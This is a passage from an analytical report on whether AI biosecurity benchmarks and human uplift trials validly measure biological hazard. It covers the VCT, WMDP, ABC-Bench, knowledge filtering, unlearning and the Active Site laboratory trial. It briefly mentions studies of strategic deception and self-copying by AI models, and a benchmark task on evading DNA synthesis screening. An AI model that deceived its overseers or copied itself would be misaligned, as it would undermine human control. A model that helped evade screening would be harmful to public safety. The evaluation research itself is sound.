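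Loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, is a different hazard from misuse but also lacks a criterion. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself. Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to rate. Three co-authors rated each pair as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on three kinds of validity, and settled differences by majority vote. They left out criterion validity because there is no accepted standard to compare the studies with.

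| Kind of validity | Question | Rated reasonable, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the study measure the intended property? | 7 |
| Content | Does it cover the whole property? | 1 |
| External | Do the findings hold outside the experiment? | 0 |

Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", one speculative and one weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The raters were not fully independent, because they could see the same AI-generated critiques of the studies, and the studies covered systems only up to mid-2025. But no plausible amount of rater error would turn zero out of 25 into a good result. Uuk and colleagues add that strong external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties because responsible researchers cannot recreate the real conditions, a limit that also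 applies to bioweapons.

### A distinct hazard or general ability?

A biology hazard test should at least measure something related to biology. Psychologists check this kind of claim by looking at whether scores on tests of the same attribute correlate (convergent evidence) and whether scores on tests of different attributes correlate less (discriminant evidence).

Suppose a developer runs four tests on many models: two on biological hazards (A and B), one on cyber hazards and one on general reasoning. The table gives two invented sets of results.

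| Pair of tests | If biology hazard is distinct | If only general ability matters |
|---|---|---|
| Biology A and biology B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Either biology test and cyber | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Any hazard test and reasoning | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The biology tests agree closely in both columns, so a developer who reported only that correlation would have shown very little. The other rows separate the two explanations. A partial correlation estimates how far A and B still agree among models with equal reasoning scores (*G*):

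*r*(AB, given G) = (*r*(AB) − *r*(AG)*r*(BG)) / √((1 − *r*(AG)²)(1 − *r*(BG)²))

This value is 0.80 in the first column and exactly zero in the second. The value of 0.80 means that the biology tests share a great deal besides reasoning.

Real scores look more like the second column. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, a gap of 0.11. The gap between the first two rows of the "distinct" column is 0.60. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in scores. It found one large dimension and a second of borderline significance, which the article describes as being good at tasks for AI agents but bad at vision and mathematics. It found no sign of a separate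 dimension for each subject.

The number of dimensions a factor analysis finds depends on which tests and models it includes. *ADELE technical blog* gives this as the reason a 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. Mixing old and new models also inflates correlations between benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the main factor is often a proxy for the number of parameters in a model. In that paper, a statistical model that separated size from capability fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that rely on scaling laws. High correlations among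 hazard tests may therefore mostly reflect large, recent models outscoring small, old ones.

The most direct evidence on a hazard benchmark comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those that could no longer distinguish between good models or that mainly tested whether a model followed the answer format. They placed WMDP in a group called "unsafe behavior", with two collections of questions on flattery and advanced AI risks. Scores on these three benchmarks agreed less with one another than with scores on tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge.

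The weak agreement within the group is unsurprising, since there is little reason to expect an exam on hazardous knowledge to agree with a test of flattery. The link with ability is more informative. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly, using either one underlying ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved predictions by only 0.016 when they paired "unsafe behavior" benchmarks with capability benchmarks, and by 0.012 when they paired capability benchmarks with each other. WMDP's group was almost as hard to separate from ordinary capability as reasoning and knowledge tests were from one another. These are group averages, and the study did not include the VCT, which might be easier to separate from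 capability.

In the same data, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, so two multiple-choice biology tests may agree partly because both are multiple-choice. A stronger check would vary both subject and format to see whether a multiple-choice biology test agrees more with an open-ended biology test than with a multiple-choice cyber test.

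Some evidence points to a difference between general science and hazardous knowledge. *FUSE* (2026) describes a bank of 3,773 questions, about 92% of which cover general scientific prerequisites. Models scored up to 16.8 percentage points lower on a narrower set of 138 questions than on the whole bank, and *FUSE* concludes that general proficiency overstates operational hazard knowledge. However, lower scores show only that the narrower questions are harder. The narrower set would also have to rank the models differently to show that it measures something else.

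*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) moves closer to biology by scoring protein sequences that 32 models generated. The rate of potentially hazardous sequences correlated at 0.82 with the rate of valid sequences and at −0.05 with the refusal rate. Part of the first correlation may come from the scoring method, since a sequence presumably has to be valid to count as hazardous. But the result fits the other evidence that models score higher on hazard measures largely because they are more capable.

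If general ability is what makes models dangerous, a hazard test that tracks it will still rank most models correctly. It will be less reliable for models whose biological knowledge doesn't match their general ability, such as a strong model whose developer has filtered virology out of its training data, or a small one trained specially on biology. A general benchmark would overrate the danger of the first and underrate that of the second. Such models are where a developer most needs a biology test, so they are also the best cases for checking whether the test measures biology.

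### Borsboom's objection

The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects the idea that a network of correlations can show what a test measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) sets out the dispute. For Borsboom, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A network can define an attribute by relating it to other terms, but it does not show that the attribute exists. For example, model size correlates with success on so many tasks that a researcher could build an orderly network around it and label the result "biological hazard".

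Freiesleben replies that Borsboom's standard is too strict for research on language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside these models for narrow behaviours, such as addition, but have not reliably found one for anything as broad as reasoning. People also need to talk about capabilities to predict what models will do, whether or not those capabilities exist as separate things inside the models. Networks in psychology are thin partly because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model.

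Adding more benchmarks only partly solves the problem. It makes the network denser, but if model size drives most of the scores, the new correlations will mostly reflect size as well. Experiments are a better answer, and Cronbach and Meehl considered deliberate intervention more powerful than repeating a test. Developers can train two nearly identical models, one with virology papers and one without, which psychologists cannot do with people. If the model trained without the papers scores lower on the VCT but not on reasoning, differences in virology knowledge have caused differences in the VCT score, which is close to what Borsboom demands.

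In such experiments, the experimenter has to check the result with tasks not used in the training, because a method for removing hazardous knowledge might teach a model to fail WMDP's multiple-choice questions while leaving it able to explain the same material in conversation. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

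With enough work of this kind, developers could show that a benchmark measures a capability coherently, meaning that its scores are stable, respond to relevant knowledge and measure something a general reasoning test does not. They would still learn nothing about how often attacks happen, because every observation concerns models or the people they advise. If the number of would-be attackers rose from ten to 10,000 while the models stayed the same, the scores and the correlations between tests would not change.

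## Do hazard tests separate groups already known to differ?

Known-groups validation checks whether a test separates groups already known to differ in the attribute it is meant to measure. If virologists and film graduates got similar scores on a virology test, either the virologists would not be real experts or the test would measure virology poorly. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* suggests testing novices alongside experts because the experts' scores alone would not reveal either problem.

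### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of separation is the standardised mean difference, *d*, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the probability that a random expert outscores a random novice is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 50% when *d* is zero and approaches 100% as *d* grows.

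Suppose a test correlates at only 0.4 with laboratory skill. A researcher recruits experts who are two standard deviations above average in skill and novices who are two below. The groups are four standard deviations apart in skill, so their average test scores differ by 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 standard deviations. The standard deviation of scores within each group is √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92, so *d* is about 1.7 and a random expert outscores a random novice 89% of the time. But if the researcher picked two people at random from the whole population, the more skilled one would get the higher score only 63% of the time.

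Comparing extreme groups makes a test look better than it is because it leaves out the people in the middle, who are hardest to tell apart. In physics education, *Surveying Graduate Students' Attitudes and Approaches to Problem Solving* (2016) found values of *d* between 1 and 2.5 for groups at different levels of expertise, but no significant difference between two groups of faculty members. Developers usually need the finer comparison, because they want to know whether a model's advice resembles that of a graduate student or an experienced virologist. A test could fail to make this distinction even if it easily tells virologists from film graduates.

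Experts and novices also differ in ways unrelated to the skill being tested. *Learning to diagnose collaboratively* cites a critic's point that the chance of having grey hair would separate senior doctors from students without measuring medical skill. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, imagine a test meant to measure suturing that instead measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would outscore students because they are better at both skills, and the test's makers might wrongly conclude that it measured suturing.

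### Virologists, biologists and novices

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports a human baseline of 22.1% on the VCT, the average score of virologists who answered questions matched to their specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later gave 60 VCT questions to ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. Without AI, these novices averaged 5.1%, with up to 90 minutes for each question.

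OpenAI's warning line allows a rough estimate of *d*. If the average virologist scores 22%, one at the 80th percentile scores about 31%, and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 11 points. If novices' scores have the same spread, *d* is about 1.6, and a random virologist would outscore a random novice about 87% of the time.

The experts had less time than the novices, so the comparison may understate the experts' advantage. The choice of questions probably overstates it. Novices did not get questions matched to their own fields, and SecureBio tested draft questions on non-experts before choosing the final set. If it dropped the questions that non-experts could answer, part of the gap comes from that selection.

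ABC-Bench, the biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, sets practical computer tasks instead of exam questions. The tasks include designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, redesigning fragments so that suppliers' safety screening does not flag them, and writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each task they finished. They could not use AI, which the researchers checked with screenshots.

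Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to people who could program but had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. The table compares the two groups on tasks with published averages for both. It also includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a multiple-answer exam on working with human pathogens.

| Test | Experts | Novices without AI |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 5% |
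| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 10% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 33% | 17% |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | 22% | 0% |

The fragment-design task does not clearly separate the groups. Only 12 experts completed it, and the standard error of their average is 12 percentage points. The true average for such experts could plausibly be from about 10% to 57%, a range that includes the novices' 17%.

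The 33% "expert baseline" also averages a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and almost none of the 12 experts scored near it. One model that scored 75% ranked at the 58th percentile, above seven of the experts. The other five must therefore have scored about 75% or more, and the seven must have averaged less than 5% for the overall average to be 33%.

Programming may explain much of the split. *ABC-Bench* reports coding errors in several experts' submissions and notes that a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, not by writing a script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that screening evasion may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity, because it requires more biological creativity and humans were most competitive with AI on it. Of the ABC-Bench tasks in the table, it also separates biologists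 from novices more clearly.

Weak incentives may also have lowered the baseline. An expert who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, less than the $50 that Zhang and colleagues paid their novice programmers. The experts also got no feedback between tasks, and *ABC-Bench* suggests that feedback would have led some to spend more time checking their work. When a developer reports that a model beats the experts, part of the margin may be because the experts were tired or poorly motivated and were using unfamiliar tools.

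### The same score from a person and a model

GPT-5.6's 55.5% on VCT-style questions is about three standard deviations above the average virologist's score, by the rough estimate above. An employer who saw that score from a job applicant could reasonably expect years of laboratory experience, steady hands and the ability to spot contaminated cultures. People gain knowledge and manual skill through the same years of work, so a test that measures only knowledge can also predict manual competence. A language model learns from text and has no hands, so its score does not support the same prediction.

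A test has what psychologists call measurement invariance if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If the groups find different questions hard, the test may lack this property. On ABC-Bench, experts scored about the same on the robot task (20%) and screening evasion (22%), whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% and 78%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 73% and 44%. The robot task relies on well-documented software, which seems to help models much more than it helps biologists. A model and a biologist with the same overall score would probably have succeeded at different tasks.

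A model's score can still predict practical results when a robot does the physical work. In ABC-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a real robot to join DNA with a standard commercial kit. A person set up the experiment, sent the model photographs of the equipment and passed back error messages. All three attempts succeeded, a higher success rate than the model had in simulation. This supports using the robot task to measure automated DNA assembly, but not work that people still do by hand.

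Comparing groups of people cannot show what a score means for a model, so researchers also need groups of models that are known to differ. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so a fairer comparison uses models that differ only in what they have learned about hazardous biology.

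### Models with hazardous knowledge removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous knowledge lowers a model's hazard scores but not its general scores. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all the training data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on biology with potentially dangerous uses. The strong filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents, and the weak filter removed fewer in the final stage of training.

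| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP biology, shortcut questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| WMDP biology, remaining questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each WMDP row. As predicted, the strong filter lowered the overall hazard score by 13 points and the general average by less than one point. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams does not explain the drop. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice with that format, both gained about two points on the remaining questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

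The filter's measured effect depends on the test format. On the full multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 28 points above chance and the strongly filtered model scored 15 points above, so the filtered model kept more than half of the advantage. But the strongly filtered model fell to chance when the test instead used the probability each model gave to each answer on its own. The filtered model may have had partial knowledge that helps only when it can compare the options, or it may have used test-taking skills that don't require knowing the subject.

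Models can get many WMDP questions right through exam technique. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently. These 405 are the "shortcut questions" in the table.

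However, a question that models can answer from the options alone may still test biology. The strong filter roughly halved the models' advantage over chance on both the shortcut questions and the rest. One explanation is that a model with some biological knowledge can recognise which option is a true statement. Deleting every shortcut question would therefore remove some evidence of knowledge as well as the effect of exam technique.

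Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between developers. When the options were not shown together, Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 36.2% and the unfiltered model 36.3%. On the full multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma scored 61.0% and the unfiltered model 52.8%. A regulator would therefore consider Gemma clearly more knowledgeable about hazardous biology only when using the full benchmark.

The filtering experiment is limited as a validation of WMDP because the filter and the test share a source. O'Brien and colleagues built the filter from papers that WMDP's makers had collected, including papers used to write its questions. The results therefore show that WMDP can detect the loss of material it was written from. A drop in scores on an independently written test such as the VCT would be stronger evidence that the filter removed hazardous knowledge more broadly, although models this small might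 score too low on the VCT to show a drop.

### Models that hide, look up or relearn

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a family of these methods that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered hazard scores slightly more than filtering did, with similarly small effects on general ability, so both kinds of model fit the simple prediction.

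After further training on harmless text unrelated to biology, the suppression quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. The suppressed models had apparently kept the knowledge, and the first test had not distinguished them from models that never had it. This may matter little for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but if anyone can download and retrain the weights, a low hazard score after unlearning could be badly misleading.

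Filtered models could also use facts they lacked when given them, a capability their scores did not measure. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A search tool might supply the same facts. A test without documents measures what a model remembers, which may not be what limits a user who has internet access.

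Extra training that teaches a model more hazardous biology should raise its score, the opposite of filtering's effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, and the models were substantially resistant to relearning. This result is hard to interpret as validation of the test, because the models may have learned little or the test may have missed what they learned.

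O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on texts full of biological errors, expecting the models' hazard scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a model can score higher on WMDP without learning anything true about hazardous biology.

### Why failures count for more

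Cook and Hatala consider it weak evidence of validity when a test scores experts and novices differently, because the two groups differ in many other ways that could explain the result. They consider it strong evidence against a test when the expected difference doesn't appear. Yet of 417 studies of simulation-based medical assessments, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those reported no other evidence of validity.

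By this standard, some of the most useful results for hazard tests are those that show a test's weaknesses. Fragment design did not clearly separate biologists from programmers, so a high score on it is poor evidence of expertise in biology. WMDP scores rose after training on falsehoods, so a small rise may not mean that a model knows more. The VCT has passed its comparison with novices, which rules out that its questions are merely confusing or answerable by anyone with a search engine. The harder comparison, between models that differ only in their knowledge of virology, has not yet been made.

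Even a test that passed every such comparison would not show the score at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's 31% warning threshold is a level of human performance on an exam. Virologists who score above it are not known to be more dangerous than those who score below it, and the gap between experts and novices is no reason to think that a model's risk changes sharply at 31%.

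## What do trials of human uplift establish?

In a human uplift trial, researchers give some participants an AI model, withhold it from others and compare the groups' performance. This comes closest, among the available substitute criteria, to testing whether a model would help someone do what they otherwise could not. Most published trials assess only written answers or plans, and very few have participants do laboratory work.

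### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest of the published laboratory trials in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so these "novices" were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology.

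An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble two circular pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure the RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues call the middle three tasks the core sequence. Staff set goals but gave no protocols, so participants had to find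 a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
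| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. For the core sequence, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. The difference among all participants just missed significance at the 5% level (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence because regular attendees in the two groups may differ in ways that random assignment no longer balances. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests.

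After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They used it to estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1.

They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group had more people complete the step in 21 cases, all except the final step of molecular cloning. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The results for the 21 steps are linked, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead carries through. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people start and make progress, though it did not clearly help them finish.

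### Why a null result was likely

A trial can easily miss a real effect when few people succeed in either group. If the true success rates are *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *z*α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*β is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 250 people in each group, whereas the Active Site trial had 76 in one group and 77 in the other.

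| True risk ratio | Success rate with AI | People needed per group | Chance that a trial of Active Site's size detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 8.7% | 2,000 | 12% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 250 | 39% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 78 | 79% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 40 | 96% |

The first row uses the combined model's estimate for the core sequence. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives similar answers. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 successes for a significant result. Even if AI had doubled the true success rate, a null result would have been more likely than not.

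The trial was too small because its designers overestimated how often novices would succeed. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside forecasters also overestimated the rates, expecting 12% and 27%.

The result is still strong evidence against large effects. The models in the trial beat most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. If access to them had made novices four or five times as likely to finish the core sequence, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. A developer therefore cannot infer from an expert-level VCT score alone that a model gives novices anything like expert ability in the lab.

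METR (2026) adds that the trial settled an argument about how well novices do unaided. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, people can judge it against that baseline. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of its researchers was a senior author of the trial.

### Trials with written tasks

AI helped novices far more on computer-based tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and ABC-Bench. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain the larger gain.

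The study's design was weaker than Active Site's. The ten novices who did the written tasks alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and the 47 programmers typically did one coding task each. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. These flaws could have shifted the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold gain.

Earlier studies found much less uplift. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same year OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was significant. These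 results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

More recent trials with biologists have found clearer gains. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written protocol with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

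Developers also use exercises that cannot measure uplift in the same way. For Claude Mythos 5.1 (system card dated September 2026), Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it 0, while two others considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. These ratings depend on each expert's guess about what they would have achieved without the model.

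In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with a language-model expert on a plan to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Graders could not reliably tell those two biologists' plans from the other three, and Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. Five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if the plant-disease specialists' teams had ranked first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise included no team without it for comparison.

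*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which the developer, Reflection, gave 20 novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's own model, Beam, and ten used a competitor, Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial cannot show this because it had no group without AI. It does show that most of the novices could do very little of this task with either model.

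Laboratory trials before Active Site's were very small. In 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with OpenAI's o1 model, and asked them to make bacteria produce a human protein. The group with o1 did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With five people in each group, a one-sided test reaches significance only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. The pilot was useful mainly for working out how to run a larger trial.

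### Why laboratory and written tasks give different answers

A model can complete a written test itself, whereas in a laboratory it can only give advice that the novice must carry out. A novice who copies the model's test answers gets roughly its score, so a large gain partly reflects the model's own performance on the benchmark. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Uplift on the VCT is therefore a poor substitute criterion for validating the VCT. The study and the VCT also share some authors.

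The possible size of an uplift ratio also depends on the baseline without AI. Novices without AI scored about 5% on the VCT, so a gain of up to about twentyfold was possible. In Active Site's cell-culture task, 55.3% succeeded without AI, so even a 100% success rate with AI would have been a 1.81-fold gain (1/0.553), well short of fourfold.

AI may also have helped most at a step that was not the bottleneck. In the internet group, 42 people managed cell culture and five of them, or 12%, finished the core sequence. If AI had enabled everyone in the group to manage cell culture and changed nothing else, about 12% of the whole group would have finished. That is less than double the actual rate, and a trial of this size would probably not have detected the increase.

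OpenAI's threat model assumes that practical troubleshooting and tacit knowledge hold novices back, so it matters where the novices in the trial got stuck. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how healthy cells look from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it unaided. Molecular cloning and virus production proved harder than expected. Cloning involves a lot of planning on paper, such as analysing sequences and choosing DNA fragments, and models often got these wrong. An expert could correct such mistakes and use the rest of the answer, but a novice may be unable to spot them. The AI group asked for cloning materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

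Some practical skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Forecasts of uplift depend heavily on whether the limit was the models or how people used them. If novices used the models badly, practice and better software could raise uplift without any improvement in the models. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though models can help interpret photographs of failed experiments. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This comparison is inconclusive because participants chose how much to use AI, and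 those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

### What a trial is a criterion for

Each participant has two possible outcomes, *Y*(1) with AI and *Y*(0) without it, but a researcher sees only one of them. Randomly assigning participants to work with or without AI makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average results estimates the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). No other evidence on hazard proxies identifies a causal effect on people so directly.

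The trial measures the effect of having access to AI, whether or not people use it well. Two people in the AI group left within 48 hours without opening a model. The main analysis correctly counts them as failures, because dropping them could bias the comparison. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Keeping AI away from the comparison group will get harder as companies build it into more software.

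The trial covers one part of the path to an attack. Suppose that an attacker must obtain materials and a laboratory, then do the biological work, then use the result without being stopped. The chance of success is the product of three probabilities, each assuming success at the stage before, and so the total uplift is the product of three uplifts:

*u*(total) = *u*(acquisition) × *u*(laboratory) × *u*(use)

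Active Site measured something close to the middle term. It gave participants a laboratory and materials and presented the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. The acquisition and use terms could be larger or smaller than 1.42, and no trial has measured them in the real world, where an attacker would also have to avoid detection.

Secrecy might change the laboratory term as well. An attacker cannot openly ask a colleague for help, so an AI adviser could be more valuable to them than it was to the trial's participants. But an attacker might also have worse equipment and less time, and so be less able to act on good advice. The participants were also motivated by hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, whereas an attacker might give up sooner or persist for years. These differences could raise or lower the effect of AI help, so nobody can estimate its effect on a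 real plot by simply scaling the trial's result.

A trial does not measure how many people will attempt an attack, and its results apply only to the kind of person it recruits. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who are already almost capable of an attack. A trial of novices could entirely miss how much AI helps them, because someone who needs help at one step might gain more from a good answer than someone who needs help at every step. METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. These trials are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

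Trials also go out of date. Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. A positive result stays informative for longer than a null one because, as a reader of an article by SecureBio pointed out, if one model gives people substantial uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too. Active Site's null result shows what models from mid-2025 did for these novices, but not what the models of December 2026 would do.

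### Standards for uplift trials

Researchers do not agree on how to run or report these trials, or even on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines based on five requirements. The outcome must capture the skill of interest, the design must isolate AI as the cause, researchers must state which people and settings the result covers, the statistics must support the conclusion, and others must be able to check the work. It recommends, for example, fixing the model version during a trial to help isolate the cause. Active Site instead added new models as they came out, which was more realistic but made it harder to tell which model produced the effect.

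Active Site meets several of the other standards. It registered its main outcome before the trial started and its analysis plan before anyone knew which group was which, and it published its code. The null result is more credible because the researchers could not have picked their main outcome after seeing the data, but this protection does not extend to the 1.42 estimate.

The guidelines also set a strict threshold of P below 0.005 for new causal claims. This makes sense for preventing false alarms, but it would make missed dangers more likely, and in a decision about safety, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. With a one-sided test at that level, a trial would need about 470 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A trial of Active Site's size would have only about a 12% chance.

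A developer who wants to reassure the public needs a test that rules out a dangerous amount of uplift, which a non-significant result does not do. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, ruling out a doubling of the success rate would take roughly 400 people per group, more than it takes to detect a doubling. The upper end of the confidence interval is therefore the most important figure in a null result, and developers should state in advance the highest value they will accept.

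Common methods would also help outsiders compare results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), with Concordia AI, is convening evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI warns that different methods can make findings about the same model look inconsistent, and that none of these evaluations "directly measure biological risk".

### Correlates of uplift

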